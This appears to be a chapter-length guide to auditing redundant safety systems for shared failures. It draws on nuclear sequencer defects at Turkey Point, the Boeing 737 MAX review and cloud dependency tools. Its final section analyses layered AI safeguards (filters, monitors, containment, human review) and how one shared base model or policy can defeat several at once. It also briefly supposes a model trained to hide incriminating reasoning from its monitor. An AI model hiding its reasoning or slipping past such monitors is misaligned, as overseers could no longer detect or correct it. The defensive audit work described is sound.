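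The auditor can therefore judge a proposed difference between two programs by whether it would change which inputs are hard. Using two programming languages might not help with the straight-line fault, because a programmer can forget the 180-degree case in any language. Requiring one team to calculate the area of the triangle between the points would probably help, because the area is zero whenever the points lie on a line, in any order. Points that are almost on a line might still cause rounding errors in both programs, so testers should concentrate on those.

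If two programs share a specification that has a gap, the covariance between their failures can stay high even when the programs are developed by different methods, because both are likely to fail on the inputs the specification leaves out.

Fixing the faults that tests find makes each version of a program more reliable, but it may also leave the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. If testers run the same tests on two versions and fix every failure, the remaining faults are those the tests couldn't find in either version, and these may affect the same untested inputs. This is a reason to have separate teams design some of the tests, not to leave known faults in place.

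#### Putting a number on the overlap

The covariance is difficult to estimate for real software because nobody can commission hundreds of versions to find out which inputs are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that diversity improves reliability over a single version, but that experts disagree about how much and that assessing a particular system remains hard.

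Direct testing can show whether redundant channels meet a target for joint failures only if the target is modest. For a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure that occurs once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 representative demands. The usual target for catastrophic failures of airliner flight controls is one in a billion hours. Testing for a joint failure at that rate would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on one system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that channels fail independently at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

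Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again because language models can produce many programs from one specification. This makes extra versions much cheaper and removes much of the old objection about cost, but the programs may still fail on the same inputs. With more versions available, an engineer can at least run them all on the same difficult inputs, choose a pair that seldom fails together, and check that pair on new inputs before relying on it.

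## How design review compares with operating experience

If nobody can test a safety system for long enough to prove it reliable, its record in service might supply the missing evidence. Turkey Point, the Florida plant mentioned earlier, is a good case for comparing design review with operating experience. In 1994 and 1995, engineers there found three defects in the same program, one through a test and two through later reviews.

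### Three defects at Turkey Point

Turkey Point's two reactors, Units 3 and 4, each have two channels of emergency equipment. The owner, Florida Power & Light (FPL), fitted every channel with a new sequencer in 1991. The design passed its reviews, factory tests and tests after installation. Each sequencer could test itself automatically, simulating a different event each hour in a 16-hour cycle. If a real emergency signal arrived, the test was supposed to stop and let the sequencer respond.

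On 3 November 1994, with Unit 4 shut down for refuelling, staff ran an integrated test of its emergency systems. The reactors share four pumps that inject cooling water, so the test signal should also have started a pump at Unit 3, but the pump stayed off. NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), which contains FPL's final account, reports that a light on the sequencer showed that the signal had arrived. Engineers reproduced the failure on an identical sequencer in the training building. By mid-afternoon they had concluded that all four sequencers had the same defect.

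The defect came from a latch that blocked certain commands. The designer added it because operators had to be able to reset the injection signal without stopping the pumps after an accident combined with a loss of outside power. NRC inspectors explain that only those accidents required the latch, but the designer also applied it to accidents in which the power stayed on. The self-test set the latch in five of its 16 steps. If a real injection signal arrived at least 15 seconds into one of those steps, the test ended as planned, but the real signal then held the latch in place and the emergency equipment didn't start.

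Four of the five steps blocked signals from the sequencer's own channel, and the fifth blocked signals from the other reactor. A sequencer running its self-test would therefore have failed to respond to a signal from its own channel 25% of the time and to one from the other reactor about 6% of the time. If the four sequencers' cycles had been synchronised, they would all have been in an affected step together for about five hours in every 16.

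Operators could still have started the pumps by hand. FPL calculated that in the worst accident they would have had about four minutes to do so before the fuel exceeded its temperature limit. In drills with outside power available, the slowest crew took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. FPL estimated that the defect had raised the frequency of core damage by about 3%.

#### Why nobody noticed sooner

The automatic self-test was off for a year or more after installation because such frequent testing was wearing out relays. FPL slowed the cycle and switched the self-test back on, and integrated tests then passed in November 1992, May 1993 and May 1994. If each test sent a sequencer one injection signal from its own channel at a random point in the cycle, there would be a 42% chance of all three passing despite the defect.

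Operating experience had exposed the defect six months before the test did. On 5 May 1994, an accidental injection signal at Unit 3 failed to start one of Unit 4's pumps. *Meeting Summary* (Herschoff, 1994) reproduces FPL's explanation of why engineers didn't find the defect then. Operators had followed their procedure and reset the sequencer before anyone looked at its status. Engineers then couldn't repeat the failure, so they replaced two suspect relays and attributed the failure to an intermittent fault. Only one step in 16 blocked a signal from the other reactor, so another attempt at a random moment would have started the pump about 94% of the time.

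While recovering from the November test, staff switched off two of the shared pumps in a way that prevented them from starting automatically. Unit 3 was running at full power and needed them. Its operators saw the alarms but assumed they were part of the test at Unit 4. The pumps stayed disabled for 2 hours and 39 minutes, until a supervisor happened to overhear a conversation about one of them.

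#### What the later reviews found

FPL hired independent consultants to examine the sequencer software, and in January 1995 their review led to the discovery of a second defect. It affected the pumps that spray water inside the containment building when the pressure there gets too high. If the high-pressure signal arrived during a window of about 60 milliseconds, the sequencer's start command could be too short to close a pump's circuit breaker.

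FPL estimated a 5 in 10,000 chance of hitting that window in one channel for each accident that needed the spray. It doubted that even sophisticated timing equipment could demonstrate the failure repeatedly. By the rule used for the Shuttle start-ups, testers would need to simulate about 6,000 accidents for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once, but the reviewers could find it by examining the logic.

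Engineers found the third defect in June 1995 while checking the fixes for the first two. After a loss of outside power, a sequencer must disconnect equipment from its supply before reconnecting it to the emergency generator. If an injection signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after the power failed, the sequencer would send open and close commands to an important group of breakers at the same time. A protective circuit in each breaker ignores a close command that overlaps an open command. The breaker would close only if the sequencer removed both commands and sent the close command again, which it did not do. The defect could affect all four channels at once.

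Testing found one of these defects and later reviews found the other two, but the original reviewers had missed all three. The later reviewers knew that the program had already failed once, and FPL had hired some of them specifically to look for problems. Their success is good evidence that review can find defects too rare for testing to catch, but weaker evidence that an ordinary review before 1991 would have found them.

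The consultants criticised the original verification plan because it "relied almost completely on testing". They thought more analysis of the requirements and design would have improved the chance of finding the first defect. According to FPL's handout in Herschoff's summary, reviewers had checked the sequencer's logic during self-testing and during its response to a real signal, but not during the transition between the two. Goldberg (1995), president of FPL's nuclear division, accepted the regulator's finding on the division's behalf in *Reply to Notice of Violation*. He wrote that FPL had lacked the expertise to review such a complex design and that its extensive testing had created "false confidence in the design review adequacy".

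### A warning from another plant

FPL had also received a warning. In July 1992, another plant's sequencer failed during an automatic test while the plant was shut down, and its staff identified a related weakness in the design. The NRC sent other plants a notice about it in February 1993, 21 months before the failed test at Turkey Point.

FPL's response to the notice dealt with the problems of a plant that is shut down, and the company closed the notice in January 1994. NRC inspectors criticised the response as narrow because it did not address whether automatic testing could disable Turkey Point's own sequencers. FPL then reopened the notice.

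The other plant was Millstone, according to the handout that Herschoff enclosed. At a meeting with the regulator in December 1994, FPL said it had thought the warning did not apply because Turkey Point's test feature could not generate a false signal and its sequencers were designed to leave test mode when a real signal arrived. The second reason described what the designers had intended, but the sequencers failed to do it properly.

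FPL had compared Millstone's failure with its own requirements, when it should have compared it with its own logic. An auditor could have rewritten the requirement as an independence claim, "No test can stop the sequencer from responding to a real signal," and traced it through all 16 steps. The engineers did the same tracing in less than a day after the November failure.

### What the event records contain

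Turkey Point is only one plant, but the NRC's June 2026 study of digital failures summarises several larger collections of events and adds two of its own.

EPRI evaluated 322 events at US plants from 1987 to 2006. Of these, 49 involved safety-related systems, and 27 of those 49 involved the same defect in redundant channels. None was an actual common-cause failure of a whole safety system. EPRI found one potential failure of this kind linked to software, a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked injection signals. The description matches Turkey Point, although the study does not name the plant.

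The other 273 events involved less important systems, and 77 of them (28%) had common defects, compared with 55% for the safety-related systems. Safety-related systems contain more redundant channels built to the same design, so a design defect in one channel is likely to be in the others too. Their higher percentage therefore doesn't show that they are worse designed. EPRI considered the less important systems more vulnerable to common-cause failure, partly because they often share power supplies and communication links.

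Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed events from January 2005 to May 2016, found 97 digital events, and classed 18 of them as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. At the Palo Verde plant in 2005, for example, a hardware failure in a system that monitors the reactor core could have affected several redundant channels. At Oconee in 2011, an incorrect torque value caused valves that should seal the containment building to stay open. Because the 18 include potential failures, the figure does not show how often redundancy was actually lost.

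Idaho National Laboratory searched 1,580 event reports for 2016 to 2023 that plants filed with the NRC and confirmed 43 as digital. Staff detected 65.9% of the failures during normal operation, 24.4% during testing, and the rest during calibration, troubleshooting and maintenance. The first two percentages correspond to 27 and 10 events out of 41, so the laboratory seems to have left two events out of this part of the analysis.

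The digital share of all reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight. Without knowing how many digital systems the plants were running in each year, nobody can say whether the systems became less reliable.

#### Failures without a known cause

The laboratory also examined an industry database of more routine problems and, in a preliminary review, identified 636 events from 1997 to 2023 as potentially digital. The cause was unknown for 433 of the 489 events involving hardware and 109 of the 178 involving software (some events involved both). An auditor who doesn't know why a component failed can't tell whether the channel beside it has the same defect.

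Operating experience can also reveal a dependency before anything fails. The European Clearinghouse, which analyses nuclear operating experience, studied 25 events involving digital systems from 2013 to 2018. In one, a plant discovered software in relays that had controlled its emergency diesel generators for years. If several generators used the same type of relay, a defect in its program could have affected them all.

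An auditor working from the plant's equipment list would probably have treated these relays as simple electrical parts. A search of event reports for words such as "software" would miss an earlier relay failure if the person who wrote the report didn't know the relay contained software. The plant could probably have learned about the software by asking the manufacturer before buying the relays.

In another of the Clearinghouse's events, a communication hub failure kept a backup processor from taking over, so the turbine shut down. About 35% of the problems the Clearinghouse studied came from the design phase and another 16% from the requirements, so reviewers had a chance to find roughly half of them before anyone built the systems.

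### Why these shares do not rank the methods

Idaho's figures leave out defects removed before a system enters service, because those defects never appear in event reports. The figures therefore don't show that operation finds almost three times as many defects as testing, or that design review finds hardly any. Suppose a new system has 100 defects. Design review removes 80 and testing before service removes 15, so five remain. Staff later find four of those during operation and one during a periodic test. In the event record, operation would account for 80% of the defects found, although it found only 4% of the original 100.

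Nobody knows the real numbers for nuclear software, and the illustration could have used numbers less favorable to design review. A developer could help by recording every defect found before service and the method that found it. The auditor could then combine that record with the event reports, although both would still omit defects that nobody has found yet.

How often a system runs also affects the figures. Turbine controls accounted for about 21% of the failures Idaho classified and feedwater controls for 19%, compared with 7% for reactor protection. Turbine and feedwater controls work continuously, so a fault in them soon disturbs the plant and somebody notices. A protection system rarely has to act, so a defect in it can remain for years, and few reported failures may only mean that it had few occasions to fail.

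About 93% of the digital failures happened while reactors were producing power, but this is a poor measure of risk because US reactors produce power about 90% of the time. Detection "in normal operation" also covers very different outcomes, from a technician noticing a blank screen to a reactor shutting down unexpectedly, as happened in 19 of the events. For a safety system, the timing of a discovery can matter more than the total number of discoveries, because a defect that might take an afternoon to fix on a drawing could destroy the reactor if it is first found during an accident.

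A fairer comparison would be to give reviewers the documents that existed before a known failure, without telling them what happened, and count the real problems and false alarms they report. The STPA trials on the cooling-water system and the fertilizer plant came close. They are stronger evidence for design review than any of the event databases, though they involved only a few systems and unusually skilled analysts.

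### How much a failure-free record proves

Suppliers sometimes offer years of trouble-free service as evidence that a system is safe. The value of that evidence depends on how many demands the system has handled. As with the Shuttle start-ups, a system that fails with probability *p* on each independent demand has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling *n* demands without a failure. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000 demands, this chance must be no more than 1% when *p* is 0.0001, which requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total required rises to about 66,000.

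| Claim to support with 99% confidence | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| No more than 1 failure in 100 | 459 |
| No more than 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
| No more than 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 |
| No more than 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

Turkey Point's sequencers had four unplanned demands in their first three years. At that rate, 46,000 demands would take nearly 35,000 years. Pooling records from many plants can help when they run the same equipment, but FPL was the only utility that had bought this sequencer. Butler and Finelli's objection to proving very low failure rates by testing applies equally to operating records.

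Evidence accumulates faster on a busier system. FPRSA-R handled 15 million flight plans before its failure, which would support a claim of no more than one failure in about 3.3 million plans. At roughly 3 million plans a year, that record was still compatible with nearly one failure a year. The supplier had also rewritten much of the software in 2021, so only the plans processed after that were direct evidence about the version that failed.

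#### Whether the demands were representative

The calculation also assumes that past demands resemble future ones, which was not true at Turkey Point. The sequencers responded correctly to three of their four unplanned demands, including a loss of outside power during Hurricane Andrew in August 1992, but the defect could not have affected any of those three.

The self-test was off during two of the demands. For the third, in November 1992, NRC inspectors recorded that the self-test was on, but FPL reported in the event report published by the NRC that it was off. The defect could not have affected that demand either way, because the demand involved a loss of outside power and the defect only blocked injection signals that arrived while outside power was available. The defect could affect the fourth demand, the accidental signal in May 1994, and one pump failed to start.

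An auditor should therefore divide the record by software version, operating mode and type of demand before counting anything. For Turkey Point, "three successes in four demands" would become no relevant successes and one failure. For the same reason, a good record for a piece of hardware is weak evidence about a new program running on it. In October 1991, FPL adopted a policy of buying models with proven reliability, which was sensible for components but would not have revealed an error in logic written for one plant.

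#### Defects that almost never show themselves

Operating experience is least useful for faults with very rare triggers. FPL assumed that accidents able to expose the containment-spray defect would occur about 1.2 times in 1,000 years, and that the signal would fall inside the dangerous window 5 times in 10,000. Together, these rates imply one failure per plant in about 1.7 million years. FPL estimated an even lower rate for the defect in the breaker commands, about one in 100 million per year.

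A defect that rare may not be worth correcting if it is the only one, especially since every correction can introduce another. The change that lengthened a delay in the Shuttle software is an example of this danger. But a program may contain many rare defects, and a long record without failures cannot show how many there are. Design review can find some of them, and engineers can then judge whether repairing each one is riskier than leaving it in place.

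Operating experience therefore has a limited but useful place in a safety argument. It can show that common conditions do not cause failures, and it can contradict a design assumption. It is much weaker evidence that redundant channels will not fail together in an accident. This is consistent with the NRC's refusal to let a reactor trip system rely on a qualitative case that includes such experience.

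### Using past events in the next review

The methods find different defects at different times, so an auditor should plan to use them together.

| Source of evidence | What it can find early | What it tends to find late | What it may never find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Conflicting commands and rare timing faults in the logic | Interactions that reviewers consider only after a failure | Parts missing from the documents, such as software in a relay |
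| Testing before service | Faults triggered by ordinary inputs | Faults that need an unusual combination of modes | Faults confined to a few thousandths of a second |
| Periodic integrated tests | Broken connections between systems | Faults present in only part of a cycle, as at Turkey Point | Faults that need a real accident to trigger them |
| Continuous operation | Faults in everyday controls | Faults triggered by rare but valid inputs, as at NATS | Faults in functions that normal operation never uses |
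| Events at other sites | Kinds of failure that have not yet happened locally | Problems that other sites were slow to explain or report | Errors in logic unique to one site |

Copying an event report into a checklist is not enough, because the next system will differ in its details. The auditor should remove the details that belong only to the original plant and turn the mechanism into a question about any system. "Does our sequencer have Millstone's fault?" invites the answer FPL gave. These questions would be harder to dismiss:

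- Can any test, alarm or maintenance function hold back a safety command, at any point in its cycle?
- Can one device receive two valid commands at the same time, and what does it do if they conflict?
- Which devices contain software, according to their manufacturers?
- What does the backup need in order to take over, and could the primary's failure remove it?
- Did one person or document supply the same setting to several channels?

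The answer should point to the program, a test result or the installed equipment, because the requirements only show what the designers wanted. Someone who did not prepare the answer should check it, particularly if the conclusion is that another site's failure could not happen here.

The auditor should also treat unexplained failures as open questions. After the May 1994 event, FPL could have asked in its next review what might stop a sequencer from acting on a signal it had received. Staff can make such questions easier to answer by recording the state of the equipment before they reset it, whenever the plant's condition allows. At Turkey Point, one indicator light that was still on in November gave the engineers the clue they had lost in May.

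In its final event report, FPL also warned that the conflict between open and close commands might affect any breaker with the same kind of protective circuit, and said it could not tell whether older relay-based sequencers might send such commands. This gave other plants a specific mechanism to look for, including those that had no digital sequencer and might otherwise have ignored the report.

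## Deciding when the audit is complete and when to repeat it

Reviewers who stop finding dependencies may have found them all, or only the ones they are good at noticing. Comparing the findings of two reviewers who worked separately gives a rough idea of which is true.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software researchers apply this method, capture-recapture, to defects. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If she also found half of all the defects, there must be 30:

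Estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25, so about five remain.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. The second assumption is rarely true. Suppose there are 75 defects, nine obvious and 66 hard to see. Both reviewers find all nine obvious ones, and the first also finds 11 of the hard ones while the second finds six, so by chance they would share about one hard defect (11 × 6 / 66). Their lists again contain 20 and 15 defects with 10 in common, but now 50 remain instead of five. Reviewers can miss the same defects because some are harder for everyone to find, which is the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs failing on the same inputs.

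*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such estimates using data from experiments in which software professionals at a NASA centre inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough to be useful, and the best one for three inspectors fell short by a median of 27%. For larger teams, the paper recommends a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Very large errors were more common when a document contained few defects, which is a problem for an audit that finds only half a dozen shared dependencies.

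The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on power supplies and the other on timing, they will share few findings however thorough they are, which raises the estimate. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking if both reviewers examined the same claims, but a low one is a poor reason to stop. The estimate never includes dependencies that no reviewer could have seen, such as a cable tunnel missing from every document.

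The auditor can also ask the reviewers how much they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero, although individual guesses could have been far too high or too low. They warn against setting a required number of defects, because inspectors may be tempted to stop once they reach it. A better test of completeness is whether every independence claim has either supporting evidence or an open finding against it.

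### Planting known defects

Another check is to plant defects and see how many the reviewers find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to Mills, who proposed it for software testing in 1972. If reviewers find eight of ten planted defects along with 12 real ones, their detection rate is 80%, which suggests 15 real defects in all. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, this estimate will be too low as well.

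Basing the planted defects on real past mistakes should help. On a copy of a plant's drawings, an auditor could connect the primary and backup power to the same source, as one update in the CloudCanary trial did. Somebody outside the review team should keep the list of planted defects and make sure none gets into the real design.

A perfect score doesn't prove that a team finds nearly all such defects, because a team that finds only three-quarters of them would still find all ten about 6% of the time. A missed defect is often more informative. If nobody notices the shared power source, the auditor should check whether the inventory included power at all, because real dependencies may be missing for the same reason.

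### What to do with a finding

In the earlier example of two servers that rely on one time service, the auditor has four options. The simplest is to remove the shared service, perhaps by letting each server run on its own clock. If the servers must agree on the time, the designers could instead add a second time service with a different source.

CloudCanary can suggest repairs of both kinds. The operator sets a goal, such as "no single component may stop the service", and says which changes are allowed. The tool then looks for ways to meet that goal by moving or adding a copy of the service, or by adding a network link. In one example from Zhai and colleagues, it proposed moving one of two database copies to a different server.

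The third option is to detect the failure in time. An alarm could sound when the servers' clocks drift apart, but it helps only if someone can fix the clocks before the servers start rejecting messages. So the auditor needs measurements of how long people take to notice and respond. At Turkey Point, for example, the slowest crew in the drills had only about 45 seconds to spare.

The last option is to accept the risk and record the reason. The record should include an estimated frequency, not just the word "unlikely", along with the evidence for the estimate, the consequences, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. It should also include any change that would invalidate the decision, such as a rise in the number of people who depend on the service.

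### What the audit record contains

A later auditor should be able to tell from the record which conclusions a change affects. The record therefore needs:

- the exact versions of the programs, settings and drawings that the reviewers examined
- each independence claim, with the evidence for and against it
- the assumptions behind each claim and where they came from
- anything the reviewers did not examine, including information that suppliers withheld
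- which reviewer found which defect, so that someone can calculate the overlap
- the decision on each finding, the reason for it and who made it
- the changes that would reopen each claim

For the time service, an entry might read: "Claim: server B keeps working if server A stops. Finding: both need time service T. Decision: add a second service with a different time source. Test: send the wrong time from each service in turn. Reopen if either service's time source changes."

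### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

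Boeing first added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling in tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. MCAS also became able to move the stabilizer farther. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS went from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Boeing did not revise the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function, and did not consistently update its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. In a later review, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with the original design: MCAS relied on a single sensor for the wing's angle to the oncoming air, it could repeat its command after resetting, and it had too much authority over the stabilizer. A false sensor reading is more dangerous when the software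 can move the stabilizer further and do so repeatedly.

The pilots were the next layer of protection. Boeing assumed that they would respond correctly to a false command within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing expected pilots to manage. If they took eight seconds, it would move just over two degrees.

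The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The review team found no studies to support the figure. FAA studies of private pilots had found that some took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction, and a NASA study found that airline pilots took much longer than the guidance assumed.

The sensor and the pilots were not fully independent layers either. Hart questioned whether certification had adequately accounted for how several alarms at once, and the shock of an unexpected failure, might affect a crew. One bad sensor could both trigger the false command and set off alarms that delayed the pilots' response. If they then switched off the electric trim before correcting the stabilizer, they had to move it with a hand wheel, which became harder to turn the faster the aircraft flew and the further the stabilizer was from its correct position.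 Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on that wheel, so a simulator drill couldn't test whether pilots could turn it.

The FAA's rule for modified aircraft requires a new assessment of the parts that change and those affected by the change. The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing had described MCAS as a modification to an existing system, which may have made it seem to need less scrutiny.

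The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, although its members already knew which function had failed. A good audit record would have made the problem easier to see without hindsight. For example, the record could have listed MCAS's speed range and authority beside the claim "Pilots can correct any false MCAS command", with an instruction to reopen the claim if either changed.

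### Checking an update before release

An aircraft's design might change a few times a month, but Google has reported 58 network updates a week. CloudCanary was built for this rate of change. It compares the fault graph, which maps how component failures combine, before and after each update.

In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, two copies of a database reach the network through different core switches. A routing change then sends both copies' traffic through the same switch. A failure of that switch would now cut off both copies, even though nobody has changed the database or its servers.

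CloudCanary finds the affected part of the graph by giving each branch an identifier calculated from everything below it. If a component changes, the identifiers of all the branches above it change too. The tool can reuse its earlier result for any branch whose identifier is unchanged.

Zhai and colleagues compared CloudCanary with INDaaS on an emulated week of 52 updates. CloudCanary finished every audit before the next update arrived, taking about five minutes on average, while INDaaS finished only one in time. This is good evidence of speed, but only six of the updates came from realistic scenarios, and the researchers generated the rest at random.

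Problems sometimes arise because somebody forgot to make a change. *When correlation (or lack of it) can be causation* (2020) describes Rex, a Microsoft tool that finds files developers usually change together and warns them if they have changed only some. An organisation could apply the same idea to its safety documents, with a warning when someone changes a function's limits but nobody revises the safety assessment.

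Configuration changes need checking too, even when the program stays the same. According to @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, Meta's configuration system can send a change to all its servers within seconds, and a bad change may disable the tools engineers need to reverse it. CloudCanary could not examine individual configuration files, so the auditor has to check those separately.

Monitoring during release can catch some of what these checks miss. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft system that monitors updates as they spread through its cloud. It caught 99.8% of bad updates to the software that manages the cloud, and 94.9% of its alarms for those updates were correct. But monitoring would probably miss a defect in a safety function that isn't used during the release.

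The following changes should trigger at least a partial audit:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A function gains authority or works in new conditions | Every claim that relies on its old limits |
| Developers rewrite a program | Whether the new version keeps the old one's checks |
| Traffic, data or power takes a new route | Components that now serve both channels |
| A setting changes on every channel | Whether the backup and the recovery tools also use it |
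| A supplier or maintenance team changes | Whether one company or person now serves both channels |
| Two channels fail together, here or at another site | Claims that the same mechanism could defeat |

The organisation should also schedule full audits at fixed intervals, because several small changes can together create a dependency that none would create alone. The right interval depends on how quickly the system changes and how much harm a joint failure could do.

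### The auditor as a shared cause

An audit is a layer of protection, and it can fail for the same reason as the design. For instance, the FAA and Boeing both relied on the four-second assumption. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a draft FAA review that began in January 2019. The draft found that Boeing had met all the certification requirements, but implied that both organisations' assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty. The FAA was still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and never finalised it.

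Auditors who rely on the designer's documents can also miss whatever those documents omit. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents and sent the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis, while important assumptions stayed in internal papers. Two auditors who read only that summary would probably miss the same problems. Their findings would also overlap heavily, so a capture-recapture estimate would make the audit look more complete than it was.

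Reviewers can also be tied to the developer by money and careers. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. The Boeing organisation that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made these decisions.

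The review team accepted delegation, which most aviation authorities use, as long as the regulator stays closely involved. Reviewers can lack independence even when the developer doesn't employ them. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), a congressional investigation concluded that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's majority staff wrote the congressional report, so it is more partisan than the international review, but both describe a regulator that failed to provide an independent check.

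An organisation can look for these links by adding a column each for the designer and the auditor to the dependency inventory, with rows for their documents, assumptions, tools, training and source of pay. If an entry appears in both columns, at least one reviewer should work without it. For example, one reviewer could trace the installed system before reading the designer's explanation, and another could look for evidence behind the figures in the official guidance. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should appoint and pay the auditors, who should be able to take a concern to the regulator without their manager's permission.

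## Finding shared dependencies in an AI safety stack

Companies that build AI systems often use one AI model to check another, so the checker may share most of its design with the system it checks. An AI system's safety stack is the full set of safeguards around it. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Many can also work as agents, running code, opening files and using other software.

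### The layers and what each one claims

A typical stack has five layers. The table gives each one an independence claim that an auditor could prove false.

| Layer | What it does | Independence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A request that defeats this training is no more likely to defeat the filters |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | An answer the filters miss is no harder for the monitor to recognise |
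| Monitor | Reads the model's reasoning or actions and raises alarms | Warning signs remain visible when training has failed |
| Containment | Limits the files, networks and programs the model can reach | A model that evades the monitor still can't leave its sandbox |
| Human review | Lets people investigate alarms and stop the model | Reviewers hear of a problem even if the monitor misses it |

The last claim is false when reviewers see only what the monitor sends them. Containment also does not stop harmful text, which reaches the user as an ordinary answer. The auditor should therefore count the layers separately for each kind of harm.

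OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the general claim that if one layer fails, others help to prevent or limit harm, or alert staff. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. After release, it relies more on the model's own alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding system. An auditor needs a list of claims for each stage, because a layer that hardly matters in training may provide most of the protection later.

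In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will check four claims, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

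These claims are specific enough to test, but one fault could undermine several of them. If training had taught a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, the last claim would be false and the evidence for the others would look stronger than it is.

### What the layers share

The inventory works as it did for servers, with a column for each layer. These are the rows most likely to show the same entry twice:

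| Shared element | How it can defeat two layers | What the auditor should request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A filter and a monitor adapted from one model overlook the same dangerous text | The ancestry of every model in the stack |
| Training data | Neither model has seen harmful requests in a particular language | Lists of the datasets behind each layer |
| Written policy | Refusal training, filters and reviewers all omit a harm that the policy omits | The policy version each layer uses |
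| Labellers | The same contractors mislabel the same examples for two layers | Contracts and labelling instructions |
| Prompts | Two models receive instructions with the same loophole | The full instructions for each model |
| Serving infrastructure | An overloaded server skips both checks | Settings for timeouts and errors |
| Evaluation supplier | One narrow set of tests makes every layer look reliable | The source of each layer's test cases |

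The base model deserves the most attention because developers have good reasons to reuse it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, mention that training a model on another AI's feedback has worked even when both started as the same model. Reusing the model saves money, but the model giving feedback may then have the same misconceptions as the one it is correcting. Using a different base model would remove that shared dependency, but it would not fix a gap in the written policy.

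### A worked example: one model behind two safeguards

Suppose a company's assistant has produced a harmful answer, so refusal training has failed. A filter checks the answer and can block it. A monitor also checks it and can hold it for a human reviewer, who decides whether to release it. The company adapted both the filter and the monitor from the same base model, B. The percentages below are invented, and each failure is independent of the others.

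| Failure | Harmful answers affected |
|---|---|
| B: the base model has a blind spot, so filter and monitor both miss the answer | 1% |
| P: the policy omits this harm, so both models and the reviewer allow it | 0.5% |
| G: the gateway that sends answers to both checks is overloaded and skips them | 0.1% |
| F: the filter makes an error of its own | 5% |
| M: the monitor makes an error of its own | 5% |
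| H: the reviewer releases a held answer by mistake | 10% |

At the top of the fault graph, an AND gate joins "the filter lets the answer through" and "monitoring lets the answer through". An OR gate under the filter joins F, B, P and G, and another under monitoring joins M, H, B, P and G. The minimal cut sets are {B}, {P}, {G}, {F, M} and {F, H}, so the base model (B), the policy (P) and the gateway (G) are single points of failure. The human reviewer (H) appears only in a set with the filter (F), because a reviewer who sees only the monitor's alarms can't catch what the monitor misses.

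If the company tested each safeguard separately, it would find that the filter missed about 6.5% of harmful answers and that monitoring, including the reviewer, missed about 15.9%. Multiplying those figures suggests that 1.0% get past both. The graph gives:

P(harmful answer gets through) = 1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999) × [1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90)] ≈ 2.3%

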